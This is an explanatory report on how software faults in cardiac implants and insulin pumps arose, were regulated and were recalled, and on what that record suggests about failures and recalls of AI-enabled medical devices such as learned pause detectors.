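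Medtronic is probably right that most patients could not judge the code, and anyone would find it difficult to judge without the hardware. But the proposal depends on a few specialists reading the code for everyone else. Medtronic also does not explain in its reply why it could not show the code to an expert under a confidentiality agreement, which would have avoided most of the commercial risk.

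Publishing the code would help most with coding faults. A reader might well spot the kind of buffer overflow that shut down one of the infusion pumps in Fu's examples. But the same reader could read the Accolade's rule about three restarts and find nothing wrong, unless they also knew how its battery aged.

If a device has a learned component, the published file would be mostly the numbers set in training, and a specialist would learn very little from reading them. A working copy would be far more useful because a hospital could run it on recordings from its own patients and count the mistakes before buying the device, which it cannot do with a maker's test summary.

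### Lawsuits after Riegel v. Medtronic

Lawsuits can also expose hidden faults, because a court can order a company to hand over code and internal documents. In 2008 the US Supreme Court restricted such lawsuits in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Charles Riegel had sued over a Medtronic catheter that burst during a procedure to widen an artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. The Court held that federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the FDA's for such a device, and that awarding damages under state law would amount to adding one.

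After the ruling, patients with implants can still sue on the grounds that a maker broke the FDA's requirements, for instance by building the device differently from the approved design. The ruling also does not generally protect devices with 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker lead that reached the market by that route. Sandler and colleagues therefore overstate the ruling's effect when they describe it as the end of product liability suits for patients with implants.

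But a patient injured by a fault in the approved design itself is much less likely to win compensation, and many software faults are design faults because every unit runs the same program. Maisel, the cardiologist who had counted the pacemaker advisories, told Congress in 2009 that the ruling would lead to less safe devices and more injuries. Makers would have less to fear from a fault, and patients' lawyers would have fewer chances to get the records.

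The main argument for the ruling is that a jury sees only the patient a device injured, while the FDA also weighs the many it helped. This is persuasive when the FDA knew about a risk and accepted it, but much weaker when a coding fault was in neither the risk file nor the list of known bugs, because nobody at the FDA had weighed that fault.

For AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on which type of FDA review the device went through. An implanted defibrillator's premarket approval would normally cover a learned component, so a patient harmed by the approved design would face the federal preemption defense that defeated Riegel's claims. If the same component were in a heart monitor with 510(k) clearance, the patient could generally sue, even though the FDA had asked for less evidence before sale.

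## Faults introduced by changes after release

Review before sale covers the software as it is at that time. Manufacturers later fix bugs, add functions and adapt the software to new phones and parts, and any of these changes can break something that worked. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, the FDA attributed 242 (7.7%) of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect when changing the software after its initial release.

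### What the 79% figure measures

The FDA's figure seems to conflict with Wallace and Kuhn's study, which put only 6% of software faults in its class for change impact, because the two classified faults differently. Wallace and Kuhn sorted faults by the type of mistake, while the FDA looked at when the mistake entered the program. If a programmer miscopied a constant while writing a product's third version, Wallace and Kuhn would have called it a calculation fault, and the FDA would have attributed it to a change.

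The figure also does not show that changing software is riskier than writing it. Suppose a product has one original version and four later ones, and each is equally likely to introduce a fault that leads to a recall. Changes would then cause 80% of the recalls because there are more of them. Finding out whether changes are riskier would require a count of the changes that did no harm, which the FDA did not give.

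The recalls are more than 25 years old and cover every type of device, so the share for implants could be quite different. Even so, the faults behind those 192 recalls were introduced after release, so a reviewer who saw only the original software could not have found them.

A newer figure based on the "software change control" cause label in the FDA's recall database would probably be too low, because the FDA files some relevant cases under other causes. For example, it filed the March 2026 Accolade correction under materials and components, although the correction repaired faults from an earlier software update.

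### How a change breaks working software

Suppose an insulin pump stores its battery charge as a whole percentage, and one routine sounds an alarm when the number falls below 20. A programmer who wants a smoother display changes the stored number to tenths of a percent, so a full battery is now 1,000. The new display works, but the alarm routine still compares the number with 20, which now means 2%, so the patient gets the warning only when the pump is about to stop.

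The alarm routine itself was unchanged, but it relied on an assumption about units that the programmer may not have known about. The FDA warns that a small local change can affect the whole system, and that the people who maintain software may not be the ones who wrote it. It adds that managers may think software needs less control than hardware because it is so easy to change, when it needs more.

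A hardware change can also introduce a fault. In January 2019 Medtronic recalled 156,957 pacemakers that could stop pacing when set to modes that sense the heart's upper chambers. According to Medical Device Network's *The biggest medical device recalls worldwide*, the suspected cause was a new circuit design in pacemakers distributed since March 2017. Two of the four reported cases involved a pause in pacing. Medtronic planned to correct the problem with a software update.

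The main defence is regression testing. After a change, the maker reruns tests that the software has already passed and compares the new results with the old ones. Engineers choose which tests to rerun by studying the design documents to work out which parts the change could affect. In the battery example, a test that drains a simulated battery and checks for an alarm at 20% would expose the fault.

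Regression testing can catch a fault introduced by a change to the display only if somebody has written a test that would reveal it and somebody realises that the change is a reason to run that test. Regression testing also cannot show whether a new function is right, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

Retraining a learned component makes it harder to choose which tests to run. An engineer who edits ordinary code can usually point to the lines that changed, but retraining can alter millions of numbers, so the developer cannot assume that any part of the component still behaves as it did. The developer can still test the new version on every stored recording. It may make fewer mistakes overall but get some recordings wrong that the old version got right, and someone then has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

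### How the FDA reviews changes

The maker of a device with premarket approval usually has to apply for a supplement before changing it. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2014) lists five kinds, which differ in how much the maker must show:

| Supplement | Typical change | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | Major redesign or new medical use | Maker submits substantial clinical data |
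| 180-day | Significant change to design, software or materials | Maker usually submits new laboratory tests, and sometimes clinical data |
| Real-time | Minor change to design or software | FDA and maker go through it together in a meeting or call |
| Special | Change that improves safety, such as a stronger warning | Maker may go ahead before approval |
| 30-day notice | Change to the manufacturing process | Maker may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects |

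Heart implants go through many changes after release. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) reports 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements in the FDA's records from 1979 to 2012, with a median of 50 supplements for each original. Most new heart implants in use had reached patients as supplements to devices the FDA had already approved, according to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*. A pacemaker implanted today may therefore be the result of many changes to the one the maker tested for the original approval.

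According to Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data*, 37% of the supplements altered the device's design or materials at least slightly. Only 23% of the 180-day supplements approved from 2010 to 2012 included new clinical data. Rome and colleagues cautioned that this does not mean the FDA fails to review supplements for safety and effectiveness. Laboratory tests are also better than clinical trials for checking many software changes, because a trial of a few hundred patients would almost certainly miss a rare coding fault. The weakness is that changes accumulate, so fifty minor, well-tested changes can together produce a device very different from the one that doctors studied in patients.

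For devices with 510(k) clearance, the maker first decides whether the FDA needs to review a change. The rule requires a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a maker generally does not need a new application for a software change that only strengthens security or only restores the device to its cleared specification. It does need one if the change creates a new risk of significant harm or significantly affects how the device performs in medical use. A maker that decides not to apply keeps a record of its reasons on file.

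This arrangement relies on the maker to foresee what a change will do. In the battery example, the maker would probably have considered a smoother display trivial and never submitted it to the FDA. A change can also add a machine-learning component to a product already on sale, as happened with the TruDi surgical navigation system. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorize certain changes in advance.

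### A security update for 465,000 pacemakers

In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, for pacemakers that Abbott had taken over from St. Jude Medical. Someone with commercially available equipment could have changed the pacemakers' settings by radio, draining the battery or pacing the heart wrongly. About 465,000 were in patients in the United States, and nobody knew of a patient harmed in this way. The FDA's safety notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, also described the risks of the update.

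The update took about three minutes in a clinic. In the meantime the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, pacing at 67 beats a minute. From its experience with earlier firmware updates, the company knew how often such an update had gone wrong. The last column here applies those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers:

| Problem during the update | Earlier rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Device reloads the old version | 0.161% | 749 |
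| Device loses the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Device stops working entirely | 0.003% | 14 |

Updating every pacemaker could therefore have disabled about 14 of them to prevent an attack that nobody had carried out on a patient. The FDA and Abbott left the decision to doctors and patients, and advised against removing the devices as a precaution. For patients who depended on their pacemaker, they suggested updating the device where staff had temporary pacing and a replacement at hand. At a clinic with this equipment, most of the 14 affected patients would probably have survived but needed an operation.

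The update seems to have gone smoothly for those who had it. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. But if the update disables one pacemaker in 33,000, only a very large study would be likely to include even one such failure.

Refusing an update can also carry an unlisted risk. Abbott had a similar security problem with its implanted defibrillators and the Merlin@home monitors that collect their data. It updated nearly all the monitors in active use remotely, but the defibrillators needed a clinic visit. Only 24% of eligible defibrillators had received the new firmware when Xiaoxiao Qian and colleagues reported a case that Elsevier summarised in *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022).

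One patient had an updated monitor but a defibrillator with old firmware. The two devices connected and disconnected several times in a short period, and the defibrillator treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to its backup mode. In that mode it shocks any rhythm above 146 beats a minute. The patient had a disorder of the heart's upper chambers that could raise the heart rate above 150, which probably led to the two shocks the patient received.

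Qian and colleagues note that these overloads happen most often when a new monitor is paired with an old defibrillator, a combination found at the time in almost 75% of the affected devices. An update to one half of the system had therefore created a problem in the other half. The patients exposed were those who had put off the second update to avoid its risks. Theirs was the first reported case, however, so the shocks may be very rare.

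### A phone app that drained an insulin pump

Tandem Diabetes Care sells the t:slim X2, an insulin pump that patients wear outside the body. Its phone app, t:connect, displays the pump's data and can control some of its functions. On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the iPhone app.

When version 2.7 of Tandem's t:connect iOS app crashed, the phone's operating system would restart it automatically, and it could then crash again. Each cycle made the app and the pump exchange more data over Bluetooth, which drained the pump's battery. If the battery ran out, the pump stopped delivering insulin, and the patient's blood sugar could rise to a life-threatening level. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the recall covered 85,863 devices, with 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April.

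Automatic restarting is normally helpful, and a pump should respond when its app connects, but the combination caused harm. A tester working only on the phone might have seen an app that crashed occasionally and recovered by itself, which would seem like a nuisance rather than a hazard. To detect the hazard, a tester had to run the app with a real pump for hours and monitor the pump's battery.

Tandem began the recall 35 days after the release, and on 26 March it told users to install version 2.7.1. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) announced that some customers' batteries were still running down quickly after that update. Tandem released version 2.8.2 on 20 August to correct the problem, more than six months after the faulty version. A first fix can fail because the engineers found only one of several ways to trigger the crash, or because they treated a symptom rather than the cause.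 The public account does not show which happened here.

The app had reached tens of thousands of people within about a month, without any clinic visits. Abbott's defibrillator firmware required a visit, and three quarters of eligible devices still lacked it long after its release. Updates that are easy to install spread faults as quickly as repairs.

### Software as the remedy for a bad battery

According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), a manufacturing problem with one of the battery's electrodes could leave Accolade pacemakers short of power. Boston Scientific planned to change its manufacturing instructions, which would help future patients. For the roughly 1.4 million Accolade devices already implanted worldwide, a software update was the only alternative to surgery.

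Boston Scientific explained how the update works in a September 2025 notice. Radio communication with a programmer or home monitor draws more power than anything else the pacemaker does. In every confirmed case, this communication caused the voltage dips and restarts that put a pacemaker with a weak battery into Safety Mode. The updated pacemaker tests itself each day by switching on the radio for a few milliseconds and measuring how the battery responds. If the battery's resistance is rising, the pacemaker raises an alert. If the resistance gets close to a dangerous level, the pacemaker turns off its long-range radio, which prevents most of the restarts but also ends remote monitoring.

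Boston Scientific released this update in August 2025 and found two faults in it within weeks:

- The software turned off full radio sessions but not the brief automatic signals that start a remote monitoring session, and these could still push a weak battery into Safety Mode.
- A magnet near the pacemaker during the daily test could produce a false result. The pacemaker then turned off its radio although the battery was fine, and the clinic lost contact with it.

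The company still recommended the update for every Accolade device. Pacing was unaffected, and the company judged that the benefits outweighed the risks of replacing pacemakers as a precaution. Its investigation later found a third possible fault, a battery reading that could get stuck, though the FDA says nobody had reported it in a patient. A further update in March 2026 corrected all three faults. In a separate letter, Boston Scientific told clinics to install the new software in person on pacemakers that a magnet had cut off, and to give each of those patients a new home communicator.

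Boston Scientific estimated in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) that, with the repaired version, 7.6% of pacemakers with the larger, longer-lasting battery would need early replacement because the battery test would turn off their radio. Those pacemakers would lose an average of 10.9% of their expected life, or about 13 months out of ten years.

The company had estimated the chance of a device entering Safety Mode during its life at 1.16% for most units of these models and 3.27% for the group it had recalled first. These estimates are not strictly comparable with the 7.6%, because they come from years of reported events and the 7.6% comes from up to three months of data on updated devices. But the figures suggest that several patients may have an early operation for each patient whose device the update keeps out of Safety Mode. The FDA notes that the low-voltage alert, which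 the battery test can trigger, may be oversensitive, and Boston Scientific is working on another update to improve the test.

Replacing a pacemaker a year early to avoid Safety Mode may still be a good trade. Boston Scientific cites a study by Caughron and colleagues in which 52% of the vulnerable patients whose pacemaker entered Safety Mode had a major complication, such as fainting, a fall with injury, or death. For someone who depends on the pacemaker, a planned operation a year early is much safer than entering Safety Mode. A patient who could tolerate Safety Mode gains far less, because entering it would usually have led to a replacement operation anyway.

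### When to change and when to wait

Both Accolade updates and the Abbott firmware were meant to address known problems, and leaving those problems alone would also have been unsafe. Some changes clearly help. Larbig, Motloch and colleagues (2018), in *Device updates successfully reduce T‑wave oversensing and inappropriate shocks*, studied 146 patients with defibrillators implanted under the skin. Some of these devices mistook the heart's electrical recovery for extra beats and gave needless shocks. Improvements to the device and its software made this less common, although the study looked back at patients from one hospital, so better care in later years may explain part of the improvement. Successful changes like these never appear in a count of recalls, which is one reason the 79% figure makes changes look worse than they are.

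Updates also cannot fix devices that do not receive them. When Abiomed reviewed its service records, it found heart pump controllers that needed hardware, firmware or software updates, according to *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026). The possible problems included an unreliable button and a failure to start, although the company had no reports of serious injury.

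Whether to update is easiest to judge when the known fault is already hurting patients and the maker has measured the risk of updating, as with Accolade after the first month, and hardest when the fault is a security weakness. Abbott's pacemaker update was expected to cause 14 total failures, so it was worthwhile only if it would prevent at least as much harm from attacks over the remaining life of the devices. The lack of attacks up to 2017 is weak evidence about that harm, because one person with a working method could use it on many patients.

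A maker can limit the danger by releasing a change to a small group first. Tandem's 224 reported injuries were about one for every 380 recalled devices. If the company had first given version 2.7 to 5,000 users and waited a few weeks, it might have seen around a dozen injuries and stopped the release. This method works much less well for rare failures. If an update destroys one pacemaker in 33,000, a first group of 5,000 patients has only about a 14% chance of including at least one case. Everyone outside the group also keeps the old fault while the maker waits.

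## Whether implants are a fair guide to AI-enabled devices

The case for using implants to predict how AI-enabled devices will fail rests on three premises:

1. In implants, software faults got through review before sale, often arrived with later changes, and came to light late, usually because a person noticed something wrong.
2. AI-enabled devices are software, and makers sell them under the same rules for review and reporting.
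3. Nothing about a learned component breaks the comparison.

If all three hold, AI-enabled devices will fail in much the same ways as implants, and people will discover the failures in much the same ways.

The recalls and reports support the premise about implants reasonably well. There are exceptions, such as Tandem's phone app, which the company recalled after 35 days. The FDA's finding that 79% of software recalls came from later changes also covers devices of every kind, not only implants. The other two premises are more doubtful.

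### Shared rules and different products

Device regulations do not deal specifically with AI, according to *AI in imaging*, an overview of the rules for imaging software. Makers follow the rules for software, with guidance from regulators on how to apply them. Regulators originally wrote those rules for hardware that changes little once it is on sale, and later extended them to software largely unaltered, according to *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*.

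Implants and AI-enabled devices also share a system for monitoring safety after sale. Everhart and Stern point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Software Medical Devices* that this system relies mainly on makers and clinicians to notice problems. They warn that regulators may miss safety problems as devices move from hospitals into patients' homes. The rules for implants and AI-enabled devices could still diverge. The FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and how to monitor them once they are in use.

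The legal part of the premise therefore holds for now, but the products are very different. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list up to June 2026:

| FDA review panel | Share of list | Entries | PMA | De Novo | 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 76.2% | 1,230 | 9 | 9 | 1,212 |
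| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 154 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Neurology | 4.5% | 73 | 0 | 4 | 69 |
| All others | 9.7% | 157 | 8 | 21 | 128 |
| Whole list | 100% | 1,614 | 21 (1.3%) | 40 (2.5%) | 1,553 (96.2%) |

Each new version of a product can have its own entry, so the list contains only about 1,195 distinct devices. Roughly a quarter of the entries are imaging machines with built-in AI, such as ultrasound and CT scanners.

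Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators need premarket approval, which only 21 of these entries have. The implants also act without a clinician. A defibrillator determines within seconds whether a shock is needed and delivers it, whereas most imaging software gives its result to a clinician, who can look at the scan and disagree. An error in imaging software usually harms a patient only if a clinician fails to catch it, so each error should cause fewer injuries than an error in an implant.

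A doctor's review of the software's output protects patients less than it seems to. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which doctors performed no better, and in some ways worse, when they used software meant to help them find breast cancer on mammograms. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) notes that emergency physicians or neurologists, rather than radiologists, may respond to software that flags urgent scans. And when a neural network has removed noise from a scan, the radiologist may see only the cleaned-up image.

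The route to market also affects what outsiders can count later. The 2006 count of pacemaker and defibrillator malfunctions relied on annual reports that makers have no general duty to file after 510(k) clearance. Software that runs on a server also involves no surgical removals to count.

Some implanted heart monitors, which record the heart's rhythm without treating it, are on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. In September 2025 the FDA cleared a version of Abbott's Assert-IQ system with two added neural networks, which Abbott had compared with the same system without the networks. According to the clearance documents, republished by the software consultancy Innolitics, Abbott argued that the addition "does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". This is close to the premise that a learned component does not invalidate the comparison between implants and AI-enabled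 devices, and one of Abbott's two networks is a good test of that premise.

### A written rule for detecting a pause

A pause is an unusually long gap between heartbeats, and a person faints if it lasts long enough. Medtronic's heart monitors normally record a pause when the gap reaches three seconds, according to *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*. An engineer could write this as a requirement to record an episode whenever 3,000 milliseconds pass without a detected beat. A tester can then simulate gaps of 2,999, 3,000 and 3,001 milliseconds and know whether the monitor should record each one.

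If a programmer types 30,000 instead of 3,000, the monitor will miss a five-second pause, which plainly violates the requirement. Every monitor running that program has the same fault, and correcting the number fixes all of them.

The rule can also give a wrong answer when the code is correct. If the signal from the heart weakens, some beats fall below the detection threshold, and the monitor records a pause that never happened. In *Clinical evaluation of a small implantable cardiac monitor*, only a third of the asystole episodes (long pauses) that the BioMonitor 2 recorded were real. So even a device with written rules can make mistakes that doctors accept as a limit of the method. But an engineer can explain these mistakes, because the missed beats are visible in the recording and their height is below a known threshold.

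### A learned detector for the same task

Makers now use neural networks to recheck the pauses the rule flags. Medtronic trained its network on more than 24,000 recordings that reviewers had labelled as true or false pauses. In a test on 2,766 recordings from 382 patients, the network removed 97.4% of the false pauses and kept 100.0% of the true ones (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*). Abbott's network, tested on 1,498 patients from 504 clinics, removed 90.6% of the false pauses and kept 99.2% of the true ones.

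Clinics have good reason to want this. Katapadi and colleagues estimated that a clinic following 600 patients would get 2,110 alerts a year that needed no action if it used Medtronic's monitors with AI, compared with 5,078 if it used other monitors, and that the difference would save 559 hours of staff time. Medtronic employs two of the researchers and paid the publication fee, but a large reduction is plausible because the written rule is often wrong. Fewer false alerts can also make patients safer if staff then have time to read the real ones.

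Suppose Abbott's network discards a real pause of 3.2 seconds. The written rule had to handle every gap correctly, but the network only has to keep a set proportion of true pauses. A network that keeps 99.2% of them discards about eight in every 1,000, and Abbott's network met its targets. An engineer who checks the network against its specification will therefore find nothing wrong, even though the patient may go undiagnosed.

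The engineer also has no line of code to correct, because the answer comes from all of the network's numbers together and none of them stands for three seconds. The network is locked, so the same recording always produces the same answer and the error is easy to reproduce. The engineer can blank out parts of the recording to see which ones affect the answer. The usual repair is to add similar recordings to the training data and retrain the network, which can change its answers for other patients.

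### Errors concentrated in one group

An overall figure can hide a serious problem in a small group of patients. In a test with 1,000 true pauses, for example, 50 might come from patients whose hearts produce an unusual signal. If the network discards eight pauses, all from this group, it keeps 99.2% of the pauses overall but only 84% of those in the group.

Abbott looked for this kind of problem and found that its network performed consistently across groups defined by sex, age, region of the United States and reason for monitoring. This evidence is useful, but the sample was small. Abbott used at most two recordings per patient, or no more than 2,996 in total, and many of those were false pauses. Even if all 2,996 had been true pauses, a miss rate of 0.8% would have produced only about 24 misses to divide among the groups. The test could have detected a very large difference between men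 and women, for instance, but not a modest one. It also could not rule out a problem in a group that Abbott did not examine.

Many other devices have weaker evidence. Lunde found that studies of AI-enabled devices often used small, similar groups of patients and excluded vulnerable ones.

A written rule can also work worse for some people. For example, a fixed detection threshold will miss more beats in patients with weak signals. An engineer can predict this from the rule, but with a neural network, someone has to suspect that it works worse for a particular group and collect enough recordings to check.

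### Distribution shift

A learned component can become less accurate, even if nobody changes it, when the data it receives in use differs from the data developers used to fit it. This difference is called distribution shift.

Suppose a network discards 0.4% of real pauses when the heart's signal is strong and 4% when it is weak. In the maker's test, one recording in ten has a weak signal, so the network discards 0.76% overall. The maker then introduces a smaller monitor that receives a weaker signal, and half of the recordings now have a weak signal. The unchanged network now discards 2.2% of real pauses, nearly three times the earlier rate.

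In this example the inputs changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The right answer for a given input can also change, which they call concept drift. If cardiologists decided that a three-second pause during sleep no longer mattered, the experts' old labels for recordings of such pauses would be wrong. An engineer could add a condition to a written rule, but a network would need new labels and retraining.

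Implants have had a similar problem. The Accolade pacemakers' rule about three restarts became harmful as their batteries aged, but engineers could identify both the rule and the condition that made it harmful. With a network, the only sign of trouble may be a lower success rate, which the maker can detect only by continuing to compare the network's answers with correct ones.

### Silent failure

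Abbott's system removes the pauses that its network classifies as false, so clinicians do not see them. If the network removes a real pause, this is a silent failure, an error that nothing in the device or where it is used reveals. A third of the patients in Abbott's pause test had their monitors because they had fainted. If such a patient faints again and the system removes the pause that caused the faint, the doctor has reason to look for a cause outside the heart.

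If a patient has several pauses, the network can discard one and still recognize another. Abbott reports that its system identified every patient with the condition, and without delay. But one patient's pauses tend to look alike, so a network that discards one is more likely to discard the next. A network that discards 0.8% of real pauses would therefore discard both of a patient's two pauses more often than the roughly 1 in 16,000 cases expected if errors were independent. Abbott limited the number of recordings per patient to keep frequent, similar episodes from biasing the result.

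Makers can reduce the danger through design. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* reports that Medtronic's network sorts pauses into "false" and "true/indeterminate", so it does not have to discard doubtful ones. Biotronik's software labels suspected false episodes but leaves them on the clinician's screen. Clinicians can then still catch errors, but staff save less time.

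Software without learned components can also fail silently, as Philips' monitoring service did when one of its settings was wrong. That setting accounted for all the missing recordings, and Philips could correct it once somebody noticed it. A neural network's errors can be scattered among thousands of correct answers without a common cause.

### What learned components share with ordinary code

An error in a learned component, like a coding fault, is normally in every copy of the product. Abbott and Medtronic run their networks on company servers, so one new version can change the results for all patients at once.

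The network also depends on ordinary code. Other programs receive the recording, match it to the right patient, scale the signal and act on the network's answer. If a programmer changes one of these programs so that it sends the signal in microvolts, but the network was trained on millivolts, every number will be 1,000 times too large. The network will still produce an answer, but it may well be wrong, and users will see what looks like a poor algorithm. The cause is a familiar kind of coding error, which an engineer can trace to a specific line of code.

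Experience with implants applies directly to faults like this, which are unlikely to be rare. Everhart and Stern studied 13,186 devices in five specialties and found that those with software had more recalls and adverse event reports in their first two years than those without. Devices with software may also be more complex or more widely used, so software may not explain the whole difference.

### The device with its users and setting

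Gerke and colleagues argue for a "system view", in which regulators assess a device together with its users and setting rather than the product alone. The FDA reviews a product, but the effect on patients also depends on who enters the data, how doctors respond and what insurers will pay for.

One of their examples starts from an FDA scenario in which software warns staff that a patient is about to become unstable. A new version gives the warning 15 minutes earlier with the same accuracy, but if patients still look well when the alarm sounds, staff may come to distrust it and respond less often. In another example, regulators approve software on the understanding that doctors can overrule it, but an insurer pays only for what the software recommends.

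Some clinics use a separate company's software to recheck the episodes that heart monitors send. Crespin, Rosier and colleagues (2023) tested one such program in *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, and it confirmed 509 of 516 truly abnormal episodes, or 98.6%. If a clinic applied it to pauses that Abbott's network had already filtered, and the two made independent errors at these rates, about 97.8% of true pauses would remain. The clinic would lose more than twice as many true pauses as with Abbott's network alone, even though each product performed as its maker had reported. A regulator that reviews one product at a time would not see this combined loss.

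Gerke and colleagues suggest that a full system view might require a regulator to approve a device for a specific hospital, perhaps with named users, after examining the hospital's staffing, training and insurers. The approval would be provisional, because the setting can change even when the algorithm is locked. If 100 hospitals adopted each of the 1,195 distinct devices on the FDA's list, regulators would need to issue nearly 120,000 local approvals. The FDA now authorizes a few hundred AI-enabled devices a year.

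Gerke and colleagues consider the full approach out of reach because regulators lack the expertise, resources and political support for it, and because human behaviour is hard to control. It would also conflict with the FDA's long-standing position that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. They propose smaller steps, such as more testing of how clinicians respond to a device, trials in the settings where hospitals will use it, and monitoring afterwards. The FDA has already taken one such step by requiring a training programme for IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease.

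The record of implants supports these smaller steps. Tests with real users under realistic conditions might have exposed both the SynchroMed programmer's confusing screen and the HeartMate Touch's unfinished commands, and they would not have required the FDA to license hospitals.

Gerke and colleagues also argue that more autonomous systems can be more predictable, because fewer people affect the result. On that view, tests before sale could predict a defibrillator's behaviour better than they predict the effect of software that advises a radiologist, even though a wrong decision by the defibrillator is more dangerous.

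### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The evidence does not support the strong conclusion that AI-enabled devices will have the same faults as implants, at the same rates. Most devices on the FDA's list advise a clinician instead of treating a patient. If a network discards a real pause while meeting its specification, the error does not fit any of Wallace and Kuhn's classes of software fault. There is also no reliable failure rate for implant software that could be applied to AI-enabled devices.

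The weaker conclusion, that the same institutions will miss the same kinds of problems, is much better supported, and it holds even if learned components are nothing like written code. Reviewers still work mainly from a maker's documents and test results, and most reports still begin when somebody notices a problem and suspects the device. The second weakness is worse for learned components because their errors are often harder to notice. Makers do have one advantage over Guidant's engineers, who often had to wait for a hospital to return a device. A company whose network runs on its own servers can keep the recordings the network discards and have experts check a sample.

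If the weak conclusion is right, recalls of AI-enabled devices will mostly involve ordinary, visible faults, such as a frozen screen or a result filed under the wrong patient. There will be few reports of wrongly discarded pauses or missed tumours. Such reports would also be scarce if learned components rarely made these errors, so a low count would not by itself be evidence of safety.

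## Recalls and injury reports of AI-enabled devices so far

By late 2024, makers had recalled about one in 20 of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list. Two research teams examined these recalls. One found that devices without reported clinical testing were much more likely to be recalled. The other found a weaker link that could be due to chance, although both teams worked from nearly the same list.

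### Two counts from one list

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 listed devices. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. Each event pairs one recall number with one device, so a single problem can count as many events, as it did with the Accolade pacemakers.

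*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and counted each recalled device once. It took the devices and their recalls from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), so the recall figures in the two papers are a single count.

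| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| End of the count | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorization |
| Effect of lacking clinical evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) where the information is missing |

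Three more months and 47 more devices explain some of the gap between 60 and 43. The rest may come from differences in how the teams matched recalls to devices, which is difficult when several clearances cover versions of the same product.

Neither figure shows how many products left the market, because makers usually correct recalled software in place and hospitals can keep using it. Windecker and colleagues describe the 860 devices without a recall as "available for clinical use", which implies that the other 43 were not, but the recalls alone don't show that.

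### How soon the recalls came

Lee and colleagues note that the share of recalls that came in the first year was about double the share for all devices with 510(k) clearance. Part of this difference could be an artefact of the list's rapid growth. Many devices on it had been on sale for only a year or two, and a device that has been on sale for one year can only have an early recall. The comparison figure comes from Dubin and colleagues' study of devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, many of which had more time to develop late problems.

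Lee and colleagues also estimated, allowing for the time each device had been on sale, that 3.4% of devices have their first recall within a year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. About 41% of the devices recalled within five years therefore have their first recall in the first year, so the early peak is not only because many devices on the list are new.

A fault that leads to a recall within months was probably there at clearance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI products. An early recall can also mean that the maker found a fault quickly. But the repairs were often slow to finish. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

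### Clinical evidence and the risk of a recall

An odds ratio of 2.8 is a large effect. If makers recalled 4% of devices with reported clinical validation, for example, it would mean a recall for about 10% of the rest. Ren and colleagues give these figures before any adjustment:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents state that there was no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
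| Documents do not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Makers recalled 30 of the 398 devices without a reported study (7.5%), compared with 2.6% of the devices that had one. The odds ratio is about 3.1, close to Lee's 2.8. The raw data of the two studies are therefore similar, and their results differ because the teams adjusted for different factors.

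Lee's team adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Ren's team considered more than 30 characteristics, including whether the product contained hardware. Containing hardware raised the hazard of recall more than fourfold. A hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups among devices not yet recalled. With these adjustments, the ratio for devices with missing information fell to 1.39.

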